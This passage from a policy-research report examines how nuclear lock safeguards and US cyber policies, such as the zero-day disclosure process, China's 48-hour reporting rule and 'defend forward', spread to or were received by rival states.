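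Podvig relies largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and he warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary. Even so, his account is more useful than the Western estimates because some of his sources worked on the systems.

#### Moscow's own reasons for central control

The Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons under tight central control long before the *Saturday Evening Post* article. At first this was partly because early bombs came in pieces that only specialized crews could put together. For about the first decade, the weapons industry, rather than the armed forces, stored and assembled them. In 1958 the 12th Main Directorate, a separate organization in the defense ministry, took over this job. Early Soviet missiles stood on duty without their warheads, and bombers did not fly patrols with nuclear weapons on board. If the leadership had ordered an attack, the directorate's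 staff would have had to take the warheads out of storage and attach them to the missiles.

Vladimir Verkhovtsev (2011), a Russian general who had headed the directorate, wrote in the Russian journal *Security Index* that strict measures against unauthorized use had applied from the weapons' first days in service. These included divided responsibilities, limited access, constant inspection and secrecy. His account is an official history and deserves some skepticism. He also claimed that Russia and the Soviet Union had never had an accident with a nuclear warhead, whereas Podvig says that nuclear accidents did occur. But the two agree about early central control, and Verkhovtsev was not trying to settle an argument about PALs, which could have given him a reason to exaggerate it.

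Soviet units also used codes before their weapons had locks. An order to release weapons included a code, which the unit compared with one the General Staff had sent in advance. A match showed that the order was genuine, but a disobedient crew could have skipped this check. A lock makes the weapon itself check the code. Soviet engineers could easily have gone from codes to locks without American advice.

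They had a strong reason to take it in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began putting quick-launch missiles in underground silos. Keeping warheads away from missiles had been an effective safeguard, but the directorate's staff now installed the warhead and handed the armed missile over to its crew. Submarines had raised the same problem earlier, because their crews had custody of nuclear weapons at sea. According to Podvig, the designers of the new command system aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

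The leadership also feared nuclear war. The officials BDM interviewed recalled that Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin forbade even discussing a preemptive strike, and that at a 1972 exercise Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a launch button and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise. The officials were describing events from decades earlier, and none of their stories concerns PALs. But a government this worried about nuclear war did not need to learn from the Pentagon that an unauthorized launch would be a disaster.

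If the Soviet locks did appear around 1970, the date fits copying and independent invention equally well. Engineers would have had several years after the American disclosures to develop a lock, but the silo missiles had also recently created the need for one. Under the adoption model, publication probably made little difference, because the idea of a coded lock on a dangerous object is easy to invent, and the published concept saved Soviet engineers little of the work of building a reliable one.

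The two-person rule provides weak evidence against close copying. Verkhovtsev describes a rule of "triple control", under which crews of at least three people work on a warhead. If Soviet officers copied the rule from an American film, they changed the number. But his article describes the Russian system of 2011 and does not date the rule, so it does not show what Soviet crews did in 1963.

Schneier (2012), in *Russian Nuclear Launch Code Backup Procedure*, repeats a Russian spokesman's story about a 1980 inspection of the missile forces' headquarters. The inspectors asked General Georgy Novikov what he would do if he received a launch order but the safe containing the codes would not open. Novikov said he would knock the lock off with a sledgehammer he kept nearby. The inspectors criticized the answer, but the General Staff's top official approved of it. The story shows that headquarters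 had launch codes by 1980, but not whether the codes unlocked a device or merely proved that an order was genuine. It also shows that senior officers worried about being unable to launch as well as about launching by mistake.

British officials could read everything the United States published about PALs, and they had much closer nuclear ties with Washington than Soviet officials did. Yet Schneier notes that British nuclear weapons used to have bicycle locks. Access to the American idea was not enough to make a government adopt it. Moscow's greater interest in central control therefore explains the Soviet locks better than anything McNaughton said in Ann Arbor, although the disclosures may have helped Soviet officials who already wanted locks to argue for them.

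### Simple concepts and complex technology

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used archives and 20 interviews to study these disclosures and three later cases. He asked why the United States shared some nuclear safeguards with rivals and withheld others, and he attributes the difference to how complex each safeguard was.

A simple safeguard can spread through a description of the idea alone. When McNaughton told an audience that a nuclear weapon could have a coded lock, he conveyed most of what they needed to know without revealing any warhead design. Governments can share such a safeguard even with an enemy they deeply distrust.

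Complex safeguards require tacit knowledge. An engineer who has read about modern PALs still doesn't know how to fit one into a particular warhead without making the weapon unreliable. Learning this takes long conversations and joint work with people who have done it, and the conversations may reveal the strengths and weaknesses of both countries' weapons. Ding argues that sharing this knowledge therefore requires trust.

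The table summarizes his four cases, with evidence on adoption added from other accounts.

| Case | Main safeguards at issue | What the United States shared | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Early PALs and the two-person rule | The concepts | Locks at an uncertain date, and strong domestic reasons for them |
| China, 1990–1999 | Warhead safety, modern PALs and protection of nuclear material | Methods for protecting and tracking material | Clear at civilian sites, uncertain at weapons sites |
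| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern PALs and security at nuclear sites | A security package worth about $100 million, without PALs | Pakistani officials say they built their own locks |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and security | Technical exchange between weapons laboratories | Some Russian practices resemble American ones, but their source is unclear |

Ding explains why the sender decided to share, not whether the recipient adopted anything. The theory could be right about why Washington talked to Soviet scientists even if Soviet engineers used nothing they learned.

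#### What each side fears

A government that shares a complex safeguard may make its own weapons less secure, because explaining how a lock works may also help a rival's engineers bypass it. The country with the safer weapons therefore often has more to lose from discussing safety than its rival does.

The recipient takes risks too. It may have to describe its warheads to the foreign engineers helping it, and it may worry that a foreign device contains a hidden "kill switch" that would let the supplier disable the weapon. Pakistani officials feared this about American locks. A published concept is much safer for the recipient than donated hardware, because its own engineers can build the device and know what is in it.

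Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies control of nuclear weapons, worried that a recipient of the locks might take more risks with its arsenal because it felt safer, an effect called risk compensation. A new nuclear power may keep its warheads apart from its missiles because it does not trust its officers or its security. With good locks, it might feel comfortable attaching the warheads and spreading the missiles around the country. Each weapon would be harder to misuse, but more weapons would be ready to fire in a crisis.

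The Soviet case does not clearly support or refute Feaver's fear. Soviet forces started keeping warheads on missiles in the second half of the 1960s, but Podvig explains this by the arrival of silo missiles that could stay ready to launch. If the blocking devices came afterward, they cannot have caused the change, although they may have made leaders more willing to continue it.

### Pakistan and the limits of law

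Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. The United States considered offering permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, but instead provided a package worth about $100 million, mainly equipment and training to protect nuclear sites.

This is what Ding's theory predicts. Fences, detectors and guard training can protect a building without anyone revealing what is inside a warhead. But a modern permissive action link (PAL) has to be built into the weapon, and neither government trusted the other enough to share the design details that would require.

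American lawyers' concerns are another possible explanation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids the recognized nuclear powers to help other states make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan is not a recognized nuclear power, because the treaty counts only countries that tested a weapon before 1967. A cautious lawyer would have good reason to refuse the transfer because a lock makes a weapon more practical to deploy, although it could be argued that a lock also makes the weapon harder to use and so does not help anyone acquire one. If the law alone would have stopped the transfer, the case is not evidence that complexity and distrust mattered.

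Pakistani officials have since said that they fitted their weapons with their own code locks, which outsiders cannot inspect. If the claim is true, Pakistani engineers developed a working safeguard after learning the general idea, without hands-on help from American engineers. Their lock may be much simpler than a modern American PAL, which would be consistent with Ding's distinction.

### Russia and the warhead safety exchange

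The United States shared more with Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, American officials feared that Russia could no longer pay to protect thousands of warheads and large stocks of nuclear material. American laboratories began working directly with Russian weapons institutes in 1992. In 1994 the two governments signed an agreement, usually called the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, to share technical information on warhead safety and security. Ding follows this exchange until 2007.

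Scientists from both countries worked on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed in advance on what they could discuss and concentrated on protocols and general techniques instead of specific warhead designs. The exchange supports Ding's claim that personal contact makes more sharing possible, but it also shows that trust was limited, since the scientists still found ways to discuss warheads without describing them fully.

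Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped start the work with Russia. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) says that Americans and Russians cooperated as peers. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests in all and the Soviet Union 715, so scientists on each side could judge what the other side told them and had something to offer in return. Joint work in basic science also made it possible to cooperate on more sensitive subjects.

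In 2011, Verkhovtsev described a Russian program to ensure that the directorate's staff were reliable, which screened all personnel with polygraphs and tested for drug use. The program resembles American reliability programs. Verkhovtsev wrote that the directorate was making successful use of international cooperation, but he did not say that the screening came from the United States. By then the United States had been helping Russia secure its weapons for years, so if Russia did borrow the program, it more likely learned of it through that direct assistance than by reading an American manual.

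### China and the laboratory exchanges

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. By Agnew's account, as Hecker relates it, Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the NPT did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

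The request supports Ding's theory. American officials had been discussing PALs in public for about 20 years, so the Chinese scientists knew the concept, yet they still wanted help. They may also have hoped to learn about American weapons in general, since they asked Agnew many questions about Los Alamos.

The legal argument against helping China was weaker than the later one against helping Pakistan. The treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as an existing one. The treaty also forbids transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but locks do not count as weapons. American secrecy law would still have limited what the engineers could say, but the officials could have looked for a legal way to help China, as the government later did with Russia.

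#### A program that left out warhead safety

Contacts grew during the next decade. Five scientists from China's nuclear weapons program visited Los Alamos in 1988, and an American group visited Lop Nur in 1990. In 1994 Hecker visited the main Chinese weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), and got a better view of the program than any American before him.

Hecker and his colleagues had already concluded that China built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked insensitive high explosive and one-point safety, a design property that prevents an accidental explosion at one point in the high explosive from setting off a significant nuclear explosion. The Americans thought China might have received Russian help with PALs by then, but this was only an opinion. Hecker's later review of Russian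 sources found that cooperation between the Russian and Chinese weapons institutes had concentrated on weapons science rather than safety.

Hecker proposed cooperation on warhead safety, in which the Chinese hosts had expressed particular interest. The State Department instead limited the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Much of Washington feared Chinese espionage and was suspicious of China's links with Pakistan and North Korea. The program held five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 it demonstrated a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing.

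The Americans were therefore offering the Chinese weapons scientists something they had little use for. Hu Side, who led CAEP from 1994, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material or on related subjects. Countries may be willing to share safeguards that their rival's most important institution barely needs.

#### The Cox Report

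In 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American warheads. The accusation caused a political uproar, and the exchanges between weapons laboratories stopped. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by spying, but had probably used it to inform its own designs rather than to copy American warheads. The panel also urged a separate assessment of scientific contacts, which it thought might be valuable for safety and control of weapons. Congress and the administration ignored this advice.

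After relations improved in 2003, General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the Chinese weapons program, set two conditions for resuming the exchanges. The Americans had to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, thought he could get agreement that it had been legal. But he could not persuade the Bush administration to call it beneficial, because the Cox Report had suggested the opposite.

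Hu explained to Hecker why Qian would not give way. Chinese newspapers had repeated the report's claims, and many readers concluded that the country's most honored weapons scientists were thieves. Even the scientists' friends and relatives seemed to believe it. Domestic politics therefore blocked cooperation in both countries, and in China the accusations had also hurt the scientists personally.

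The State Department decided to leave warhead safety out of the program five years before the Cox Report, so the report cannot have been the reason. This timing supports Ding's theory, because distrust had blocked cooperation on the more complex subject before the scandal ended cooperation on the simpler one.

But the Chinese case also suggests that officials' trust can matter more than scientists' trust. The American and Chinese scientists liked and respected each other, and their contacts were not obviously newer than those between American and Russian weapons scientists. The Chinese delegation came to Los Alamos in 1988, four years before Hecker first visited the Russian institutes. The Russians may still have had a head start, because American and Soviet scientists had worked together before that visit, notably when they measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. The larger difference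 was in Washington, where officials feared Russia's weakness and were suspicious of China's growing strength. Their views determined what the scientists could discuss.

Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement between the two countries on nuclear security, according to the NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats. In July 2026 the NTI held an unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts at a training center outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

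### How much four cases can show

Ding's theory fits all four cases, but so do several others. The only simple safeguard is also the only one from before the NPT. Between 1963 and the 1990s, the law changed, the Cold War ended, and warheads and their safeguards became more sophisticated, so nobody can use these cases to separate the effect of complexity from the effects of those other changes. A better test would include a simple safeguard that the United States considered sharing with a distrusted rival in the 1990s, or a complex one that it considered sharing with the Soviet Union in 1963.

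Another possible explanation is that American officials overcame their distrust when they were frightened enough. They shared the most with Russia, whose unguarded material seemed the most urgent danger to the United States. Pakistan makes this explanation less convincing, because Americans were very frightened about Pakistani weapons after 2001 and still did not provide PALs. The complexity of PALs helps explain why the United States paid for site security but did not share the locks.

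Ding's research on civilian industries suggests that experts share more in private. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which funds this work, he described international associations of nuclear power companies and airlines that keep most of their discussions secret. Operators of badly run power plants are more willing to share safety data if only their peers will see how they rank. Ding's early conclusion was that "private naming and shaming" works better than public exposure in some of these industries. However, companies within each industry share a reputation, because one company's accident frightens the others' customers. Weapons laboratories in rival countries have no customers in common, so the finding may not apply to them.

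### What recipients changed

The best evidence that China changed its behavior comes from its civilian nuclear sites. In 1994 Hecker found safety and security practices at the China Institute of Atomic Energy lax or nonexistent. He has visited China about 40 times since and says these practices have changed dramatically. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other places. An experienced foreigner could see these changes in equipment and operations. They followed visits, training and joint work, and there is no sign that publication alone would have produced them.

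Contact also changed what Chinese experts thought they needed. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, Chinese colleagues answered that it was not a problem in China. Persuading them to examine the danger before the Olympics took several visits and workshops. In the adoption model, these meetings raised the Chinese experts' estimate of how much harm a safeguard would prevent. A published document might do the same, but skeptical readers cannot raise objections and get answers as they can in a meeting.

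It is less clear what the Chinese weapons complex adopted. Hecker writes that the Americans are not sure how much of the improved civilian practice reached it, because they lost direct contact after the Cox Report. Elsewhere in the same essay, Hecker credits the cooperation with greatly improving security at all Chinese nuclear sites, on the grounds that the weapons laboratories could learn from China's civilian institutes. That is plausible, but Hecker helped run the program and naturally hopes it succeeded, so the admission of uncertainty deserves more weight.

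China adopted a complex warhead safeguard without the help it had sought from American weapons designers, but it had to do more of the work itself and used some of its last nuclear tests on it. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. After a test on July 29, 1996, China claimed to have shown that its devices could use insensitive high explosive. It may have drawn on published American research, espionage or Russian advice, but Hecker does not trace the source.

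China's approach to aviation safety shows that a country can greatly change a borrowed practice and still get the result. American regulators protect pilots and technicians who report mistakes. In China, fear of being punished for such reports was one of the main obstacles to safer flying, Ding told Schmidt Sciences. Chinese authorities responded by increasing the punishment for failing to report. This is localization in Acharya's sense, since they kept the American goal of thorough reporting but pursued it with a method that suited their own institutions.

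In one important case, Chinese weapons scientists apparently did follow a published American model. After signing the test ban in 1996, China needed a way to keep its warheads safe and reliable without exploding them. The American method, widely described in the open literature, combines old test data, computer simulation and new laboratory experiments. Hecker believes CAEP decided to emulate it. But CAEP also recruited scientists who had trained in the West, and Hecker thinks their most valuable contribution was an understanding of how people in American laboratories think and work.

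## Cyber doctrine: disclosure rules, restraint and forward defense

American cyber policy is easier to study than nuclear policy because the main texts have clear publication dates and security companies can observe some of what foreign hackers do afterward. Between 2014 and 2018, the US government published a procedure for disclosing software flaws, promised to avoid certain kinds of hacking, and announced that it would confront foreign hackers on foreign networks. The procedure and the promises limit American hackers, so they count as safety practices in a broad sense. The announcement was an offensive doctrine, and it is a useful comparison because rivals might copy it more readily than the limits.

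### How the United States decides whether to reveal a flaw

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Intelligence agencies look for these flaws so they can break into foreign computers. But a flaw that an agency keeps secret also stays unfixed on computers at American hospitals and power companies, and somebody else may find it. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware spread around the world using a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built and failed to keep secret.

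The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government's procedure for choosing between revealing a flaw and keeping it. ("Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that each agency has at stake.) Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

1. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the secretariat and recommends revealing or keeping it.
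2. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies.
3. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
4. If they disagree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA and Cyber Command, which use flaws, and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State, which have other concerns.
5. If the board decides to reveal the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so.
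6. If the board decides to keep it, the board looks at the decision again every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are using the flaw, the members have one business day to reconsider.

The board can also warn only selected organizations or restrict how agencies use the flaw. Agencies need not submit flaws to the board if they bought them under a nondisclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared them under certain terms.

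The US government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zetter Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and not in the way the charter required. So the government did not follow its own procedure for the first three years. A lawsuit forced it to release the original charter in 2016, and the White House published a revised one in November 2017.

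In *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, White House cybersecurity coordinator Rob Joyce explained that the White House published the charter to win the American public's confidence, so the aim was not to influence rivals. Joyce opposed revealing every flaw because adversaries "will certainly not end their own programs to discover and exploit vulnerabilities".

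Foreign readers can copy the procedure, but they cannot easily tell how well it works. Officials used to say they revealed more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the first public figures. Agencies revealed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including 10 that the board had kept in earlier years. If the 90 percent figure held for the 29 new ones, the board kept about three new flaws that year. But the document does not give the number kept, and the intelligence agencies do not record how many of the revealed flaws were fixed. The policy could also change quickly. Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, told Zetter Zero Day that the Trump administration might make keeping flaws the default.

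### What the allies published

Britain published its own Equities Process on November 29, 2018. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* noted that this was one year and two weeks after the American charter. Australia and Canada have since published similar rules. All three countries presume that the software's maker should be told about a flaw. The Australian and Canadian rules also require that each decision to keep a flaw secret be reviewed within 12 months, much like the American annual review.

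Some of the names match too. The American board is called the Equities Review Board, and *CSE's Equities Management Framework*, from Canada's Communications Security Establishment, uses the same name for the Canadian one. Britain and Australia each have an Equity Board. Because such names are arbitrary, the matches suggest that the allies borrowed from one another. Canada's criteria also include whether an ally supplied the flaw and had already assessed it under a similar process.

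They do not show that the allies learned the procedure from the published charter. GCHQ (2018), the British signals intelligence agency, said it was publishing its process for the first time, which implies that the process already existed. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote in *Responsible Release Principles for Cyber Security Vulnerabilities* that it had been telling makers about flaws "for many years". These agencies constantly exchange intelligence with the NSA and could have discussed the VEP in private. The American publication probably influenced their openness more than their procedures, though they were under other pressure as well. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, noted in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the British rules reflected many principles it had already urged on governments.

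There is also some evidence of adoption in practice in Britain. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* says that staff from IPCO, the body that oversees British surveillance, observed a meeting of the Equity Board and planned to observe at least one more. Regulations gave this oversight a legal basis in December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. No outside body is known to have observed a comparable Chinese meeting.

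### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued rules on software vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still lists the 48-hour deadline.

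| | American and allied processes | China's 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those that government agencies find or obtain | Those that companies find or hear about |
| Who tells whom | The government tells the maker | The maker tells the government |
| When | After officials decide that disclosure is better | Within 48 hours, usually before a fix exists |
| Main choice | Whether the government gives up a flaw it could use | None for the company, which must report |

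The published Chinese rule does not copy the VEP, because it increases the number of flaws the government knows about without requiring the government to disclose any of them. The government may still have its own secret procedure for deciding what to do with the reports.

Some other provisions of the Chinese rules resemble practices that Western software companies had followed for years. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* notes that the rules encourage companies to reward people who report flaws. Chinese officials could have learned these practices from industry without reading the American charter.

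The Chinese government had also started to treat flaws as a national asset before that charter appeared. In 2017 it stopped Chinese researchers from traveling to foreign hacking contests, where they had been disclosing flaws to the products' makers for prize money. The head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 said that year that flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* translates a June 2019 draft of the rules, which cites Chinese cybersecurity and national security law as its basis.

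China seems more likely to have copied a different American project. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a public contest for programs that find, exploit and fix software flaws without human help. China began holding similar government-backed contests in 2017. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) says these contests could help both attackers and defenders. If Chinese officials did borrow the idea, they took about a year to adopt an American method of finding flaws, but they have not published anything like the American method of deciding whether to disclose them.

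### Where the Chinese reports go

Cary and Del Rosso traced the reports through several government databases. The ministry passes them to the police and to CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners are supposed to use the information to protect customers. The partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. They also include Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem, and a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defense.

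The MSS also collects flaws through a separate database, a supply that the 2021 rule did not create. The number of partner companies grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023, and each must supply a minimum number of flaws a year. By adding up the minimums, Cary and Del Rosso estimated that the partners provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. The estimate is based on what the companies have promised, and outsiders cannot count what they deliver.

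The rule seems to have reduced what the public learns. One Chinese database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Flaws should appear there as makers fix them, so Cary and Del Rosso suspect that many makers never hear about the flaws reported to the ministry. At least one foreign company said it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry but receiving no reports from others in return.

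Whether Chinese hackers use the reports is harder to establish. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says flatly that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Cary and Del Rosso's evidence is that hacking organizations have access to the reports and that, according to Microsoft, Chinese groups used more zero-days in the rule's first year. They do not trace any flaw from a company's report to an attack. They also acknowledge that the system may help Chinese security companies detect intrusions earlier, so for China the rule could be partly a safety practice.

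Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* (2025) found a later drop, from 12 zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023 to five in 2024, followed by ten in the part of 2025 it covered. The company thinks China may be saving its best flaws for a crisis, but acknowledges that outsiders may be seeing less of the activity. These counts can't test whether the rule helps state hackers if a rise is taken as evidence that they are using the flaws and a fall as evidence that they are stockpiling them. The evidence that the Chinese state receives more flaws is much stronger than the evidence about what it does with them.

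Competition has also led some Americans to worry that their country collects too few zero-day vulnerabilities. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a later Atlantic Council report, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) asks whether the United States has the supply chain to support more offensive operations against China. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, reads the report as a call to strengthen American exploit development.

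In 2026 the Trump administration also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI systems discover. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note from the law firm Wiley, lists its managers as the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War. The note presents Gold Eagle as one of several options for companies, and the clearinghouse is meant partly to get flaws fixed, so it is very different from a legal duty to report. But a Chinese official could point out that it too involves the military in handling flaws before the public knows about them.

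### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. One is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or impair its services in breach of their obligations under international law. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, had proposed a similar rule in a speech in Seoul that May. China and Russia therefore endorsed a rule close to one the United States had published months earlier. But the same negotiation also produced language they wanted on state sovereignty, so the speech explains only part of their agreement.

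Australia, Britain and Canada later published accounts of how they follow the UN norms. These accounts are self-reported, but publishing them is a further step than endorsing the norms. Russia acted very differently. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the experts' report, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

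Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed hacking group. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, in some cases keeping access for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a conflict.

China could argue that the norm allows preparation for an attack, because it forbids causing damage but not gaining access. The United States has apparently relied on the same gap. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American hackers had placed code inside Russia's power grid. A rival that studied American behavior as well as American speeches would have had little reason to think the norm covered preparation.

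### The promise not to steal trade secrets

The United States says it spies for national security but does not steal foreign companies' secrets to help its own companies. President Obama put this limit in a public directive in January 2014. On September 25, 2015, Obama and Chinese leader Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage.

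The security company FireEye then counted 262 successful intrusions by 72 suspected Chinese groups between early 2013 and June 2016, 182 of them at American companies, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that intrusions had fallen by 90 percent in two years. These are only the intrusions that FireEye could see, mostly through its customers and investigations, so a shift to more careful hacking would look much the same as a real decline.

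FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents' agreement. The agreement therefore cannot have caused the decline, although it may have helped to continue it. The threat of American sanctions in 2015 also came too late to have started it. The indictment of five Chinese army officers in May 2014 fits the timing much better, as does Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began earlier.

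The timing of Obama's directive also fits, but little else suggests that China was copying it. After the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents on American hacking in 2013, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* wrote that the leaks had demonstrated American "hypocrisy and arrogance". The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* argues that none of the usual explanations involves China accepting that private companies are illegitimate targets. The state controls so much of the Chinese economy that the American distinction between spying for the country and spying for its companies makes less sense there.

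Chinese leaders may also have had reasons of their own to stop some of the theft. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* raises the possibility that army units were hacking companies for private profit. Some former officials and experts in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* questioned whether purely commercial theft had ever been a priority for the central government. If they are right, Xi gave up little by promising to end it, and gained more control over the army.

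The hacking did not stop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* noted that security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical companies within three weeks. In early 2016 The Christian Science Monitor described research by the security company CrowdStrike, which thought the hacking was moving from the army to the security ministries. In December 2018 the United States charged two men with hacking companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security and accused China of breaking its promise. CNAS (2018) concluded that the threat had been "transformed, not diminished".

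On paper, the promise spread quickly. Britain obtained a similar commitment from China in October 2015, and the leaders of the G20 countries, including Russia, endorsed the principle that November. The United States had not proposed it to the UN experts earlier that year, probably because it expected China and Russia to block it, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017). The American directive had already been public for more than a year by then. The new factor between the UN and G20 meetings was a bargain between presidents under the threat of sanctions.

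### Defend forward

In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a cyber strategy of "defending forward", which means disrupting attacks at their source, including attacks too small to count as war. Before that, it had relied mainly on defending its own networks and threatening to retaliate. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organization, called its version "persistent engagement" because its teams would contest adversaries' operations continuously. Around the American elections that November, the command reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian company that had spread propaganda online.

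The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett supplied much of the reasoning. They argued that computer networks keep rival states in constant contact, so a state that waits to be attacked keeps losing ground. Threats of punishment do little, because most intrusions are too minor to justify carrying them out. But rivals have mostly avoided cyberattacks severe enough to count as armed attacks. Fischerkeller and Harknett took this as a sign that rivals tacitly accept an upper limit, and they called activity within it "agreed competition".

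In a 2018 article, they argued that persistent engagement could also clarify which operations are acceptable within the limit. When the United States disrupts some kinds of intrusion and tolerates others, a rival can infer where the boundaries are. If the rival adjusts and the United States responds consistently, both may develop shared expectations that they could later write down. This is tacit bargaining, in which states negotiate through their actions. On this theory, publishing the doctrine helps a rival interpret American operations but would teach it little without the operations themselves.

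Healey objected in 2019 that the same interactions could worsen conflict. A rival may see an American operation as a new attack and respond, and each side may then believe the other started the exchange. Healey thought the strategy might work but warned that its supporters were too confident, and wanted the government to look for evidence that the strategy was provoking adversaries.

Iran's behavior gives the objection some support. Its nuclear program was the target of Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010 and reporters attribute to the United States and Israel. In April 2012, a second attack wiped data in Iran's oil industry. That August, hackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. In a leaked 2013 document, the NSA blamed Iran for the Aramco attack and credited it with "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". Iran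 seems to have learned a method of attack from its enemies' attacks, without a published doctrine to guide it.

The tacit-norms argument is hard to test. Russian hackers entered several American government departments in 2020 through software made by SolarWinds, and Volt Typhoon kept its access throughout these years. Both operations are evidence against the hope that persistent engagement would quickly narrow what rivals attempt. Supporters can answer that neither was an armed attack, but rivals had generally avoided armed attacks before 2018 too.

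### How China and Russia received the doctrine

Lyu Jinghua, a retired Chinese colonel, wrote in October 2018 that the Pentagon had moved from "active cyber defense" to "defending forward", and treated the change as a turn toward offense. Lyu was writing in English for American readers, so the article may not reflect discussion inside the Chinese military. But in its 2019 defense white paper, China similarly accused the United States of undermining strategic stability by seeking more capability in several fields, including cyber. The Kremlin's spokesman said the 2019 report about the power grid pointed to a possible cyberwar.

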